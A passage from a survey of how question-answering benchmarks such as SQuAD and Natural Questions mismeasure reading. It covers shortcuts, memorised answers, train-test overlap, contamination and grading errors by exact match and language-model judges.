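|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD 2.0 development set | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| High overlap, answerable | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| High overlap, unanswerable | 53.7 | 71.4 |
| Gap | 37.1 | 18.1 |

The larger model relied on overlap about half as much. Its score on the ordinary development set was only 6.8 points higher, so much of the improvement did not show up in the usual test. Training for six passes through the data instead of one made little difference here, with gaps of 35.9 and 18.8. Longer training, which the paper's title mentions, helped much more in natural language inference.

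The measure has a weakness, because a system that answers too readily would show a gap even if it ignored shared words. The original wording of the same questions has less overlap, so it provides a natural comparison. If the gap grows when only the overlap increases, the shared words must be responsible.

Some questions in Natural Questions, such as "angel of my life", are paired with a page that is on the right subject but lacks the requested fact. The page shares misleading words with the question, so these questions test whether a system is matching words instead of reading, without anyone having to write distracting sentences.

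### Current models

Bandel and colleagues note that their models were small for the time when they published. Current models seem to depend much less on the shortcut, and results on SQuAD 2.0 provide some evidence of this. A system that only matched words and types would answer most of the dataset's unanswerable questions, because each passage contains a plausible wrong answer. But the models Sekharan and colleagues tested in 2026 answered only about a tenth of them. The dataset has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen some of the questions during training, but a large change since 2017 is still the most likely explanation.

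Irrelevant text can interfere with a model's answers even when it shares no important words with the question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes experiments that put an unrelated sentence before a request for a fact. The standard sentences, on topics such as mechanics and the weather, shared no words with the subject of the request or the correct answer. The models still gave the correct answer a lower score than they did without the sentence. Sentences about another country's geography had the same effect, as did a different fact about the same country. The experiments tested recall rather than reading, but they suggest that a model can fail a distractor test for reasons other than word matching.

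Changes to the wording can also cause errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines their effect on BoolQ and three other benchmarks, with models ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Such tests check whether a model still answers correctly when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, systems made the opposite error by treating sentences with different meanings as if they meant the same thing. A model that depends on matching words could make both mistakes, but unusual wording may also cause errors for other reasons. A test that keeps the word overlap constant and changes only whether it misleads therefore detects the shortcut more clearly.

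## Answering from memory instead of from the passage

The NQ-Open test set contains the question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie". The training set contains "who does max voice in a goofy movie", and both have the gold answer Jason Marsden. A system that remembers the training example can answer the test question correctly without reading any text about the film.

There are three main ways to reach a right answer without reading:

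- The training set contains nearly the same question, as in this example.
- The training set contains the same answer to a different question, so a system can guess from the answers it has seen.
- The model learned the fact in pretraining, when it processed a huge collection of text before any training on the dataset.

All three raise scores. Recalling a fact from pretraining is legitimate on closed-book NQ-Open, but a system that remembers a near-copy of a test question may know little else about the subject.

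### Removing the question or the passage

If a system can answer without the passage, the test doesn't require reading. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked five datasets for this problem. To make a question-only version, they replaced each passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. To make a passage-only version, they paired each passage with a random question but kept the original answer. They then trained systems on these versions.

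The table shows some of their results. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where they are token F1.

| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
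| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test gives a system 20 sentences from a story and removes one word from the next sentence. When the missing word was a verb, a system that saw only the incomplete sentence did slightly better than one that also saw the story. Who-did-What and CNN remove a name from a sentence about a news event.

SQuAD, which Kaushik and Lipton call unusually carefully designed, held up much better, partly because of its format. The other datasets in the table let a system choose from a set of candidates, while a SQuAD system has to find the start and end of the answer in the text.

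The 4.0 also depends on the model. Kaushik and Lipton used QANet, a neural network without the large-scale pretraining of later language models, so it had few stored facts to draw on. In their question-only test, it also had to find the answer among random words. The pretrained model in *Knowledgeless Language Models* that got 39.7% right without a passage could write its answers freely. Models can now answer more of SQuAD's questions without the passage than they could in 2018.

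Answer options make it even easier to answer questions without the passage. In *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023) trained one system with passages and another without them on RACE++, a set of English exam questions from China with four options each. The system without passages answered 59.1% of questions correctly, compared with 86.8% for the system with passages and 25% for random guessing. In one of their examples, the question is about a charity, and "sick children" is the obvious choice even without the passage.

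A question-only score measures how many points a system can get without reading the passage. A system given the passage may still read it, even when it could have guessed the answer.

### Copying from the training set

Answering from memory is easier on Natural Questions than on SQuAD, because 79% of the pages in the Natural Questions development set also occur in its training set. SQuAD is split by article, so its test articles don't appear in its training set.

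Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested a rule that copied answers from the training set without analyzing the page's text. It found the training question that shared the most words with the new one, giving more weight to rare words, and returned the long answer recorded for it. On the development set, 37.7% of the answers it gave were correct and its F1 was 32.4. That was higher than the F1 from always choosing the first paragraph (27.8) and about three-fifths of that of the best system in the original paper (54.8).

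Some of these successes come from different questions that share a long answer. One paragraph about an actor may give both a date of birth and a birthplace, so a rule that copies the paragraph can answer either question correctly. Copying a short answer requires a closer match between the questions.

### Near-copies in NQ-Open

Many questions in Natural Questions ask the same thing in different words, probably because Google's filter favoured popular queries.

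In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) counted the test questions that duplicated a training question. For each of 1,000 test questions, they collected up to 50 training questions with a similar answer. Three annotators judged whether any of these asked the same thing and had the same answer. Two people labelled the same 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time.

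"Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets" found duplicates in the training set for 32.5% of NQ-Open test questions, and those questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates each. The share of test questions with duplicates was 33.6% for TriviaQA and 27.5% for WebQuestions.

The researchers inspected 100 pairs of duplicate questions, and 81 differed by only one or two words. Another 14 required recognizing some paraphrasing, such as "who led the conquest of the incas in south america" and "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru". The other five required more understanding of language.

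A computer search of the whole NQ-Open test set found that 63.6% of the questions share a gold answer with some training question. This is a weaker form of overlap, because two unrelated questions can both have the answer "8", and knowing the answer to one doesn't mean a model can answer the other.

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems on each of three groups of questions: those with a duplicate in the training data, other questions whose answer appeared there, and questions whose answer did not. The table shows the exact-match scores on NQ-Open.

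| System | All questions | Duplicate in training | Familiar answer only | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD (open-book) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (open-book) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR (open-book) | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the most similar question's answer | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

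FiD (Fusion-in-Decoder) retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages and combines them to write an answer. T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters that answers without retrieval, still beat FiD on test questions that duplicated training questions. One possible reason is that exact match rewards the wording of the recorded answer, which T5-11B had learned from the training set.

BART, a smaller closed-book model, almost never answered a question correctly when the answer was missing from its training data. A program that copied the answer to the most similar training question scored about as well overall. BART's score of 26.5 is therefore weak evidence that it can recall facts in general.

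The last column probably exaggerates how badly systems handle new material. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and famous people, are less likely to appear in that group. Its questions may be harder partly because the answers are obscure, and not only because they are new to the systems.

### How many points the duplicates are worth

If duplicates make up 32.5% of the full test set, they contribute 0.325 × 71.3 = 23.2 points to FiD's score, about 45% of its 51.4 points. For T5-11B, they contribute 0.325 × 77.2 = 25.1 points, roughly 70% of its 36.6.

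This calculation assumes that the 1,000 questions are representative of all 3,610. Sampling error alone puts the share between about 41% and 49% for FiD and between 62% and 75% for T5-11B. The calculation also assumes that the annotators found all the duplicates, and any they missed would increase the shares. T5-11B had trained on the development questions too, which Lewis and colleagues didn't check for duplicates.

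About 31.1% of questions have only a familiar answer (63.6 − 32.5), and 36.4% have a new one. As a check, weighting the three groups' scores by their shares of the questions gives overall scores of 50.8 for FiD and 35.4 for T5-11B, close to the reported totals.

But not every point on a duplicate comes from memory. FiD could have answered many of these questions from its passages anyway. A better measure of the effect on the score is what happens without the duplicates:

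| | All questions | Duplicates removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 40.9 | 10.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 15.3 | 21.3 |

The duplicates therefore raise FiD's score by up to about 10 points and T5-11B's by up to about 21. The true effect may be smaller, since questions that many people ask are probably easier to answer even without a duplicate. Removing the duplicates also widens FiD's lead from 15 points to almost 26.

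Search agents trained on NQ-Open today have the same advantage. In *Search-R1*, training without search doubled a model's score. A gain of 42 points on the duplicates alone would be enough to produce that increase.

### Changing the answer in the passage

When a passage and a model's memory agree, a correct answer could come from either. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited passages so that the two disagreed. In one example, the question is who the US fought in World War 1, and the passage states that the country declared war on Germany in 1917. The researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", so a system that follows the text should answer "Taiwan".

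For questions from Natural Questions whose answers were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers, they automatically replaced the answer in the passage with a random answer of the same type from the dataset. They tested a version of T5 they had trained to answer from one retrieved passage, and counted only questions it had answered correctly from the original text.

Their main measure is the memorisation ratio:

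*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions for which the system still gives the original answer, and *p*ₛ the share for which it gives the substitute. If the system gives the original 20 times out of 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%.

The researchers then added altered passages to the training data to teach the system to follow the text. The table shows the ratio before and after this change, along with exact match on unaltered passages.

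| Questions | Memorisation ratio | Exact match, unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Development set, answer seen in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Development set, new answer | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA, a set of news articles | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The system relied on memory mainly when it had seen the answer before. Teaching it to follow the passage instead of relying on memory lowered its score on the training questions but raised it by seven points on questions whose answers it had not seen.

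Larger models relied on memory more. For familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Training with poorly chosen passages also increased the ratio. This is reasonable, because an answer from memory is more likely to be right if the passage often lacks the answer.

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a very different result for FiD, which had a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions when trained with many passages per question. This can be consistent with its much higher score on duplicates. FiD might use memory to choose among names that appear in its passages, and Longpre and colleagues' method removes the remembered name from the text. If so, a low ratio would show that FiD seldom gives an answer missing from the text, but memory could still influence its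 ordinary answers.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the system never knew the original answer. This is the most likely explanation for the 1.5% on new answers. The system had answered those questions correctly with the original passage, but it may have read the answers there without already knowing them.

The altered passages were also harder for people. Human graders asked to mark the answer in a passage chose the recorded answer for 91% of the original passages and 82% of the altered ones. Awkward text may therefore have caused some of the system's errors. For example, one altered passage says that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", and the system answered "the oiled bird".

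Ignoring an altered passage can also be reasonable. When the researchers replaced a date or a number with a name, the system still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. A careful reader would also suspect a mistake if a passage gave a person's name as the date of an event.

### Whether newer models follow the text

Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how convincing the altered text is. It cites a 2024 experiment in which models followed fluent, specially written false passages 96% of the time. Replacing one name in a Wikipedia paragraph makes a less convincing passage, because the rest of the paragraph may still fit the original answer.

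Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that the task also affects how models respond when a passage contradicts what they believe. They identified each model's belief by asking the same question in several ways, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief or contradicted it. Some contradictions were plausible and others absurd. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party.

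Contradictions between the passage and a model's memory had little effect when the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. They lowered scores when it had to paraphrase or draw an inference, even though the instructions were to use only the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the largest gap of the six models, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that matched its memory.

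GPT-5.2 evidently had the opposite problem too, relying on the passage even when told to ignore it and answer from memory. Under that instruction, its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when a plausible passage did not, and 71.8% when the passage was absurd.

Sun and colleagues didn't use Natural Questions or SQuAD, but their results suggest that memory should interfere less on SQuAD than on BoolQ, because SQuAD mostly asks a system to copy words from the passage, while many BoolQ questions require an inference. On an ordinary test the passage is usually true, so the same reliance on memory would raise the score.

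The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were least likely to change their answers to match the supplied text when the facts change over time or are disputed. These traits predicted whether a model would keep its original answer better than the fact's popularity did. On Natural Questions, a model may therefore give an outdated answer about a television series even when the passage contains a newer one.

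Researchers still use Longpre and colleagues' method. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark for techniques that help models use documents better, includes Natural Questions with both original and altered passages.

Nobody has found a reliable way to switch off a model's memory during a reading test. Some researchers have looked for one in attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that heads which favour memory can start to favour the passage, or the reverse, when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly.

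### Test material in pretraining data

Contamination means that test material appears in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the dataset, web pages that discuss its questions, collections of questions and answers that developers use to teach models to follow instructions, and deliberate training on the test.

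In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched several large text collections for material from 24 benchmarks. They divided each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred in the collection. The table shows the results for 1,000 items from SQuAD.

| Collection | Dirty SQuAD items |
|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 2.8% |
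| DCLM-baseline (text up to 2022) | 40.1% |
| Web crawl, early 2025 | 2.7% |
| Next web crawl, early 2025 | 33.0% |

For reading tests, the researchers searched the collection for the passages, not the questions. The 40.1% figure therefore shows that many of SQuAD's paragraphs are in the collection, which is unsurprising because they come from popular Wikipedia articles. It doesn't show that SQuAD's questions and answers are there too.

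Low figures don't rule out contamination either. The Pile includes a copy of English Wikipedia, yet the search marked only 2.8% of SQuAD's passages as dirty. It required exact matches, so it could miss a passage whose facts were all in The Pile if the article had later been edited or was formatted differently.

There is some evidence that the questions have also leaked. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which collects reports from many researchers, lists SQuAD 2.0 among the test sets reported as contaminated for OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

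Researchers can estimate how much contamination raises a model's score by comparing its score on the whole test with its score on the part that seems clean. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives such estimates for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, is included for comparison.

| Dataset | Marked as contaminated | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B model | Gain, 405B model |
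|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| BoolQ | 96% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |

The training data may have contained some of SQuAD despite the zero. With a looser threshold, much of SQuAD counted as contaminated, but the models did no better on those items.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, also found that contamination had little effect on Natural Questions scores. One or two of seven older models gained significantly from it, depending on how they measured overlap. On TriviaQA, five to seven gained significantly, perhaps because trivia websites print questions and answers together. They warn that developers have often underestimated the effect of contamination on other benchmarks, where it raised some scores by more than 15 points.

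These estimates suggest that copies of the test questions add only a point or two to scores on Natural Questions. They don't measure how much a model answers from memory. A model can learn who voiced Max from an article about the film without seeing the question. Such a question counts as clean, so recall also raises the score on the clean part, and comparing the two parts hides most of its effect.

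A developer who excludes NQ-Open's test set but trains on its public training set still includes reworded versions of about a third of the test questions. Searching for exact matches, as Meta did to remove test questions from the data for Llama 3's later training, would catch "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" but not "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

### Why a Wikipedia test cannot separate reading from recall

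Suppose a model already knows a share *m* of the answers and can find a share *r* of the others by reading. Its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*. Two very different models can then have the same score:

| | Already knows | Finds by reading, out of the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 80% |

Model A is the better reader, but you can't tell from the score alone. Almost every large language model was trained on Wikipedia, so *m* is rarely close to zero, and it tends to grow with model size. A larger model can therefore score higher on a reading test without reading any better.

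Running the same questions without the passage gives a rough estimate of *m*. Lucky guesses make the estimate too high, and it is too low if the passage reminds a model of facts it could not recall from the question alone. Researchers could instead keep only the questions a model gets wrong without the passage, but each model would then face a different test, probably made up of more obscure questions.

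A model can still answer from memory when the test questions are secret, as they are in Google's official test set, because the answers are on public Wikipedia pages. The questions can also leak. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can enter training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output.

New articles about recent events would work until developers train models on them. Altered passages last longer, because an answer that researchers have just made up cannot be in a model's training data. A test could include each question twice, once with the original passage and once with a plausible altered one, and give credit only if the model answers both correctly. A model that always answered "Germany" from memory would get no credit. The test would also penalise a model that interpreted the altered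 passage correctly but rejected its answer as false, so the instructions would have to ask for the answer given in the passage, whether or not it is true.

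## Correct answers that string matching marks wrong

NQ-Open includes the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" Its gold answers include "Peking" but not "Jicheng", a much older name. A system that answers "Jicheng" is correct but scores zero on exact match.

NQ-Open lists only 1.8 gold answers per test question on average, and correct answers can miss the list in several ways:

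- **Detail.** "1960" and "July 4, 1960" both say when the 50th star joined the United States flag, but neither matches the other.
- **Length.** "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" does not match "1995".
- **Punctuation.** The scoring program deletes the hyphen in "s-block", and the resulting "sblock" does not match "s block".

Token F1 helps a little. The answer about the flag scores 0.5 and the sentence about Jordan scores 0.25, but "Jicheng" still scores 0. The survey *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists these two metrics as the standard ones for six of ten short-answer datasets, including NQ-Open.

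### Twelve systems judged by people

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured how many correct answers exact match rejects. They drew 301 random questions from the NQ-Open test set and collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems. Two of the researchers, who could search the web for evidence, judged each answer without knowing which system had given it or whether it was on the gold list. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third person decided those. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the gold lists and scored the systems again.

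The table shows seven of the systems. InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, answered from memory, once without examples and once after seeing 64 questions and answers from the training set. The others searched Wikipedia and had trained on the dataset. The last column is the exact-match score divided by the human one.

| System | Exact match | Human judgement | Share of accepted answers that match |
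|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 | 45% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 78% |
| FiD | 47.8 | 64.8 | 74% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 69% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 74% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 73% |

The 12 systems scored 24 points higher on average when people graded their answers than under exact match. Giving InstructGPT 64 examples raised its exact-match score by 21 points but its score from human graders by only four, so the examples mainly taught it to answer briefly.

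The ranking of the systems also changed when people judged the answers. EMDR² had the best exact-match score, but InstructGPT with examples came first in the human evaluation. The rank correlation between exact match and human judgement was 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation for token F1 was slightly higher, at 0.37.

Most of that disagreement comes from the two InstructGPT entries. Without them, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.66. Exact match therefore works fairly well for comparing systems that have all learned the dataset's style of answer, but very poorly for comparing those systems with a chatbot.

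With 301 questions, each human-graded score has a margin of error of about five points, so InstructGPT's lead of less than three points over the next systems is uncertain. The researchers also kept all the original gold answers, so a system still got credit for repeating a wrong one.

Kamalloo and colleagues sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected:

| Reason | Share | Example |
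|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" |
| The question has a list of possible answers | 20.6% | The United States Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly |
| More or less detail | 15.0% | "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as the site of a football game |
| Ambiguous question or wrong gold answer | 14% | "K'iche" recorded as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, instead of "Mestizos" |

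Better string comparison could fix much of the first group. The others need longer lists of accepted answers, a decision about how much detail to require, or corrections to the dataset.

### Two other human evaluations

The same problem had appeared earlier in EfficientQA, a 2020 competition to build question-answering systems that used little memory. The competition tested them on new questions collected in the same way as those in Natural Questions. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes how three people rated each answer from the best systems as definitely correct, possibly correct (correct under some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. Two raters had to agree on a label.

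| System | Size limit | Exact match | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | none | 54.0 | 65.8 | 78.1 |
| FB Hybrid | none | 53.9 | 67.4 | 79.9 |
| UCLNLP-FB | 500 MiB | 33.4 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| NAVER RDR | 500 MiB | 32.1 | 42.2 | 55.0 |

In the 500 MiB category, UCLNLP-FB won on exact match and NAVER RDR won on human ratings. UCLNLP-FB finds a stored question similar to the new one and returns that question's answer. Its stored questions include those in Natural Questions, so its answers may have matched the annotators' wording more often.

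Human raters also disagreed about which answers to accept. For "who has the most superbowl rings", three raters gave three different verdicts on "Pittsburgh Steelers", which is correct if the question is about teams. Two of them rated "Tom Brady" definitely correct, although two coaches have more rings.

Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues examined 50 questions with definitely correct answers that exact match had rejected. In 60% of them, a rejected answer meant the same as the gold answer, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE". Ambiguous references accounted for 20%, differences in detail for 14%, and wrong gold answers for 2%.

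Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran the same comparison on chatbots in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*. They judged five systems' answers to 3,020 NQ-Open questions and published the results as a dataset called EVOUNA. For string matching, they used exact match for FiD, but for the chatbots and GPT-3.5 they accepted any answer that contained a gold answer.

| System | String matching | Human judgement |
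|---|---|---|
| FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 |
| ChatGPT | 57.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 |

Even with the more lenient rule, string matching took 14 to 17 points from the four language models, compared with ten from FiD. The order changed less than in the experiment with InstructGPT, and only FiD and ChatGPT swapped places. (The paper also prints a second set of human scores with a different order, but those do not fit its other results.)

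EVOUNA's human scores are probably still too low. Wang, Cheng and colleagues judged answers against the gold list even when it contained a factual error. For *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), Feng, Zhang and Chen had people fact-check 400 answers from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA parts of EVOUNA. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are factually right, while only about 4% of those marked correct are wrong.

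### How the errors can mislead developers

Feng and colleagues also show how these errors can lead to a bad decision. They had two language models answer questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and give a confidence level for each answer. A developer might adjust these levels to match how often the model is right, then have it give only answers above a chosen threshold.

The researchers tested this on 141 answers, of which people judged 115 correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers. Its errors therefore all made the models look less accurate than they were, and their stated confidence look too high. Adjusting the confidence clearly improved it when answers were scored by exact match, but made it less accurate when they were scored by the human labels. When the models had to be 80% confident to answer, the adjustment withheld 57 more correct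 answers per 100 and only eight more wrong ones.

A repeat with 255 new questions pointed the same way, but the loss was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Longer lists, looser matching and trained graders

The most direct remedy is to add alternative names to the gold lists, which Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber did in 2021 using a database of facts. Kamalloo and colleagues object that this works only for answers in the database, which seldom contains numbers or common phrases.

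Another approach, used in an older set of questions called CuratedTREC, is to write each gold answer as a pattern that allows for variations. When Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven systems on 444 of its questions, the patterns underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-Open. The two tests used different questions and systems, but the patterns probably explain part of the difference. However, people have to write the patterns by hand.

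A grader can also accept any answer that contains a gold answer, but this can include answers that mention the gold answer only to deny it. In the confidence experiment, this method reduced the number of correct answers marked wrong from 48 to 19 out of 115, but it also accepted two of the 26 wrong answers.

Trained equivalence models estimate whether two answers to a question mean the same thing. BEM, which is based on BERT, was trained on pairs of answers to SQuAD questions that people had compared for meaning. On NQ-Open, it accepted more than half of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected.

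The next table shows how several graders did on the EVOUNA answers that Feng and colleagues checked. A perfect grader would have zero in both columns. The row for language-model judges covers three ways of asking the same model to compare an answer with the gold list.

| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Token F1 | 67% | 7% |
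| Contains a gold answer | 28% | 6% |
| BEM | 15% | 40% |
| PEDANTS, another trained model | 16% | 32% |
| Language-model judges | 16–20% | 3–7% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

Exact match did so badly here because most of the answers came from chatbots, which tend to write full sentences. BEM and PEDANTS accepted most of the correct answers but also far too many wrong ones.

FactForm, the researchers' own method, accepts answers that match the gold list and checks the rest against Wikipedia passages. It searches for those passages using only the question, so a plausible wrong answer cannot affect which ones it finds. The researchers fixed the method and the criteria for success before they collected the human labels, which makes the result more convincing. FactForm's advantage is that it rejects fewer correct answers, but it accepted more wrong ones than the strictest language-model judge.

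### Language models as judges

A language-model judge receives the question, the gold answers and a system's answer, and marks the system's answer correct or incorrect. In 2023, such judges already agreed with human judgments much better than exact match did, but they could misjudge long answers.

Kamalloo and colleagues could find no source for 47 of the 86 answers that people had rejected from InstructGPT when it was prompted without examples. When used as judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of these 47 answers, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted nine. InstructGPT was grading its own answers, so it may have repeated the same factual errors. As a result, it scored 77.1% by its own grading, compared with 71.4% by human grading.

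Some of these cases are debatable. For example, the researchers count Jack Nicholson as a false answer to the question of who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. Nicholson received the award in 1976, but for a film released in 1975, so a judge could reasonably accept that answer.

On EVOUNA, GPT-3.5 mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. It agreed with people on 93.6% of FiD's short answers but only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long ones, and it ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems, while people ranked it first. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its agreement with people to 80.4% on Bing Chat's answers but lowered it to 90.2% on FiD's.

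Newer judges agree more closely with people. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared graders on 1,288 answers to questions from HotpotQA, 2Wiki and two other reading tests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people, exact match scored 0.22, token F1 0.40 and the best judge 0.85. That judge did worst on questions about occupations, at 0.35. For example, it accepted "hip hop artist" when the gold answer was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician", but the human checker did not. The researchers found little sign that models graded their own answers more generously.

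Three projects from 2026 report that judges agreed with people about 90% of the time or more on other tests. In *DocScope*, which asks about long documents, several judges agreed with people on more than 96% of 150 answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* reports 90% to 93% agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which also ranked four leading models in the same order as people did. In *Beyond Case Law*, a test of legal questions, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers.

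An agreement rate does not show how far a judge moves the average score, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the judge's scores differed from people's by only 1.4 points on average. The legal judge's errors were more one-sided, with correct answers rejected in 10.8% of all cases and wrong ones accepted in 0.9%. As a result, it gave GPT-4o about 62%, while people gave it 72%.

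The choice of judge also matters. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, an Indian language, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.57 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.81 for the 12-billion-parameter version. Even the larger version scored one correct answer 1 out of 5 because of its wording, while Google's Gemini scored it 5.

String matching may still be enough for ranking systems whose answers are mostly names. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, metrics based on shared text correlated above 0.85 with human scores for whole systems. Language-model judges were better at determining whether a particular answer was right.

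A judge can also ignore the gold answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced gold answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to judge answers against the replacements. A judge following its instructions would accept an answer that matched the replacement and reject the true one. When the replacements were random answers of the same type, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 on NQ-Open fell from 97.6% to 64.2%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%.

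Most of these errors came from rejecting answers that matched the false gold answer, apparently because the judges relied on their own stored knowledge. When the replacement gold answer matched the judge's own answer, its accuracy hardly changed.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues treat this as a failure because they expect a judge to follow the answer it is given. But when a dataset's gold answers are outdated or wrong, a judge that ignores them may grade more fairly. The score then depends partly on what the judge model learned in training, and it doesn't show which gold answers the judge ignored. The effect is probably smaller for real errors than for random ones, since Llama 3.3 lost only 3.5 points when the wrong gold answers were plausible rather than random.

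### Audits of the gold answers

A better grader cannot fix a test whose questions or gold answers are faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for such faults in 15 benchmarks, including three reading tests. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong gold answers.

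| Dataset | Questions checked | Bad questions | Wrong gold answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 36% |
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 29% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 19% |

Only about 2% of the gold answers were wrong. Most faults were in questions too open for anyone to list every acceptable answer. SQuAD 2.0 also has nonsensical questions, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A crowdworker apparently changed "is" to "isn't" to make an ordinary question unanswerable.

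These counts are minimums because the researchers did not inspect questions on which all the models agreed with the gold answer. But some people would have kept questions that the researchers removed.

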